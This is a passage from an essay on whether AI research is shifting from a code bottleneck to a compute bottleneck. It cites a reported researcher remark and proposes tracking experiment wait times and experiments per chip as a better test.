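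There is less evidence of a shift towards compute. According to Barlark, one Anthropic researcher interviewed by METR reported being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" and no longer on code. Others described trying many more experiments at the same time. This fits the models, in which code is the bottleneck first and compute later. But a few remarks can't show how common this experience is, and the Anthropic researcher listed ideas before compute.

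A compute bottleneck might not show up at all in how people spend their time. A researcher whose experiment is waiting for chips usually starts something else, so a full cluster can hold back research while everyone stays busy. Time records would show a shift towards review, but to detect a shortage of chips, a laboratory would need to track how long experiments wait to start, how much computation each one uses, and how many lead to an improvement. OpenAI counts experiments per person. A published quarterly count of experiments per chip used would be a better test of the compute bottleneck than any figure released so far.
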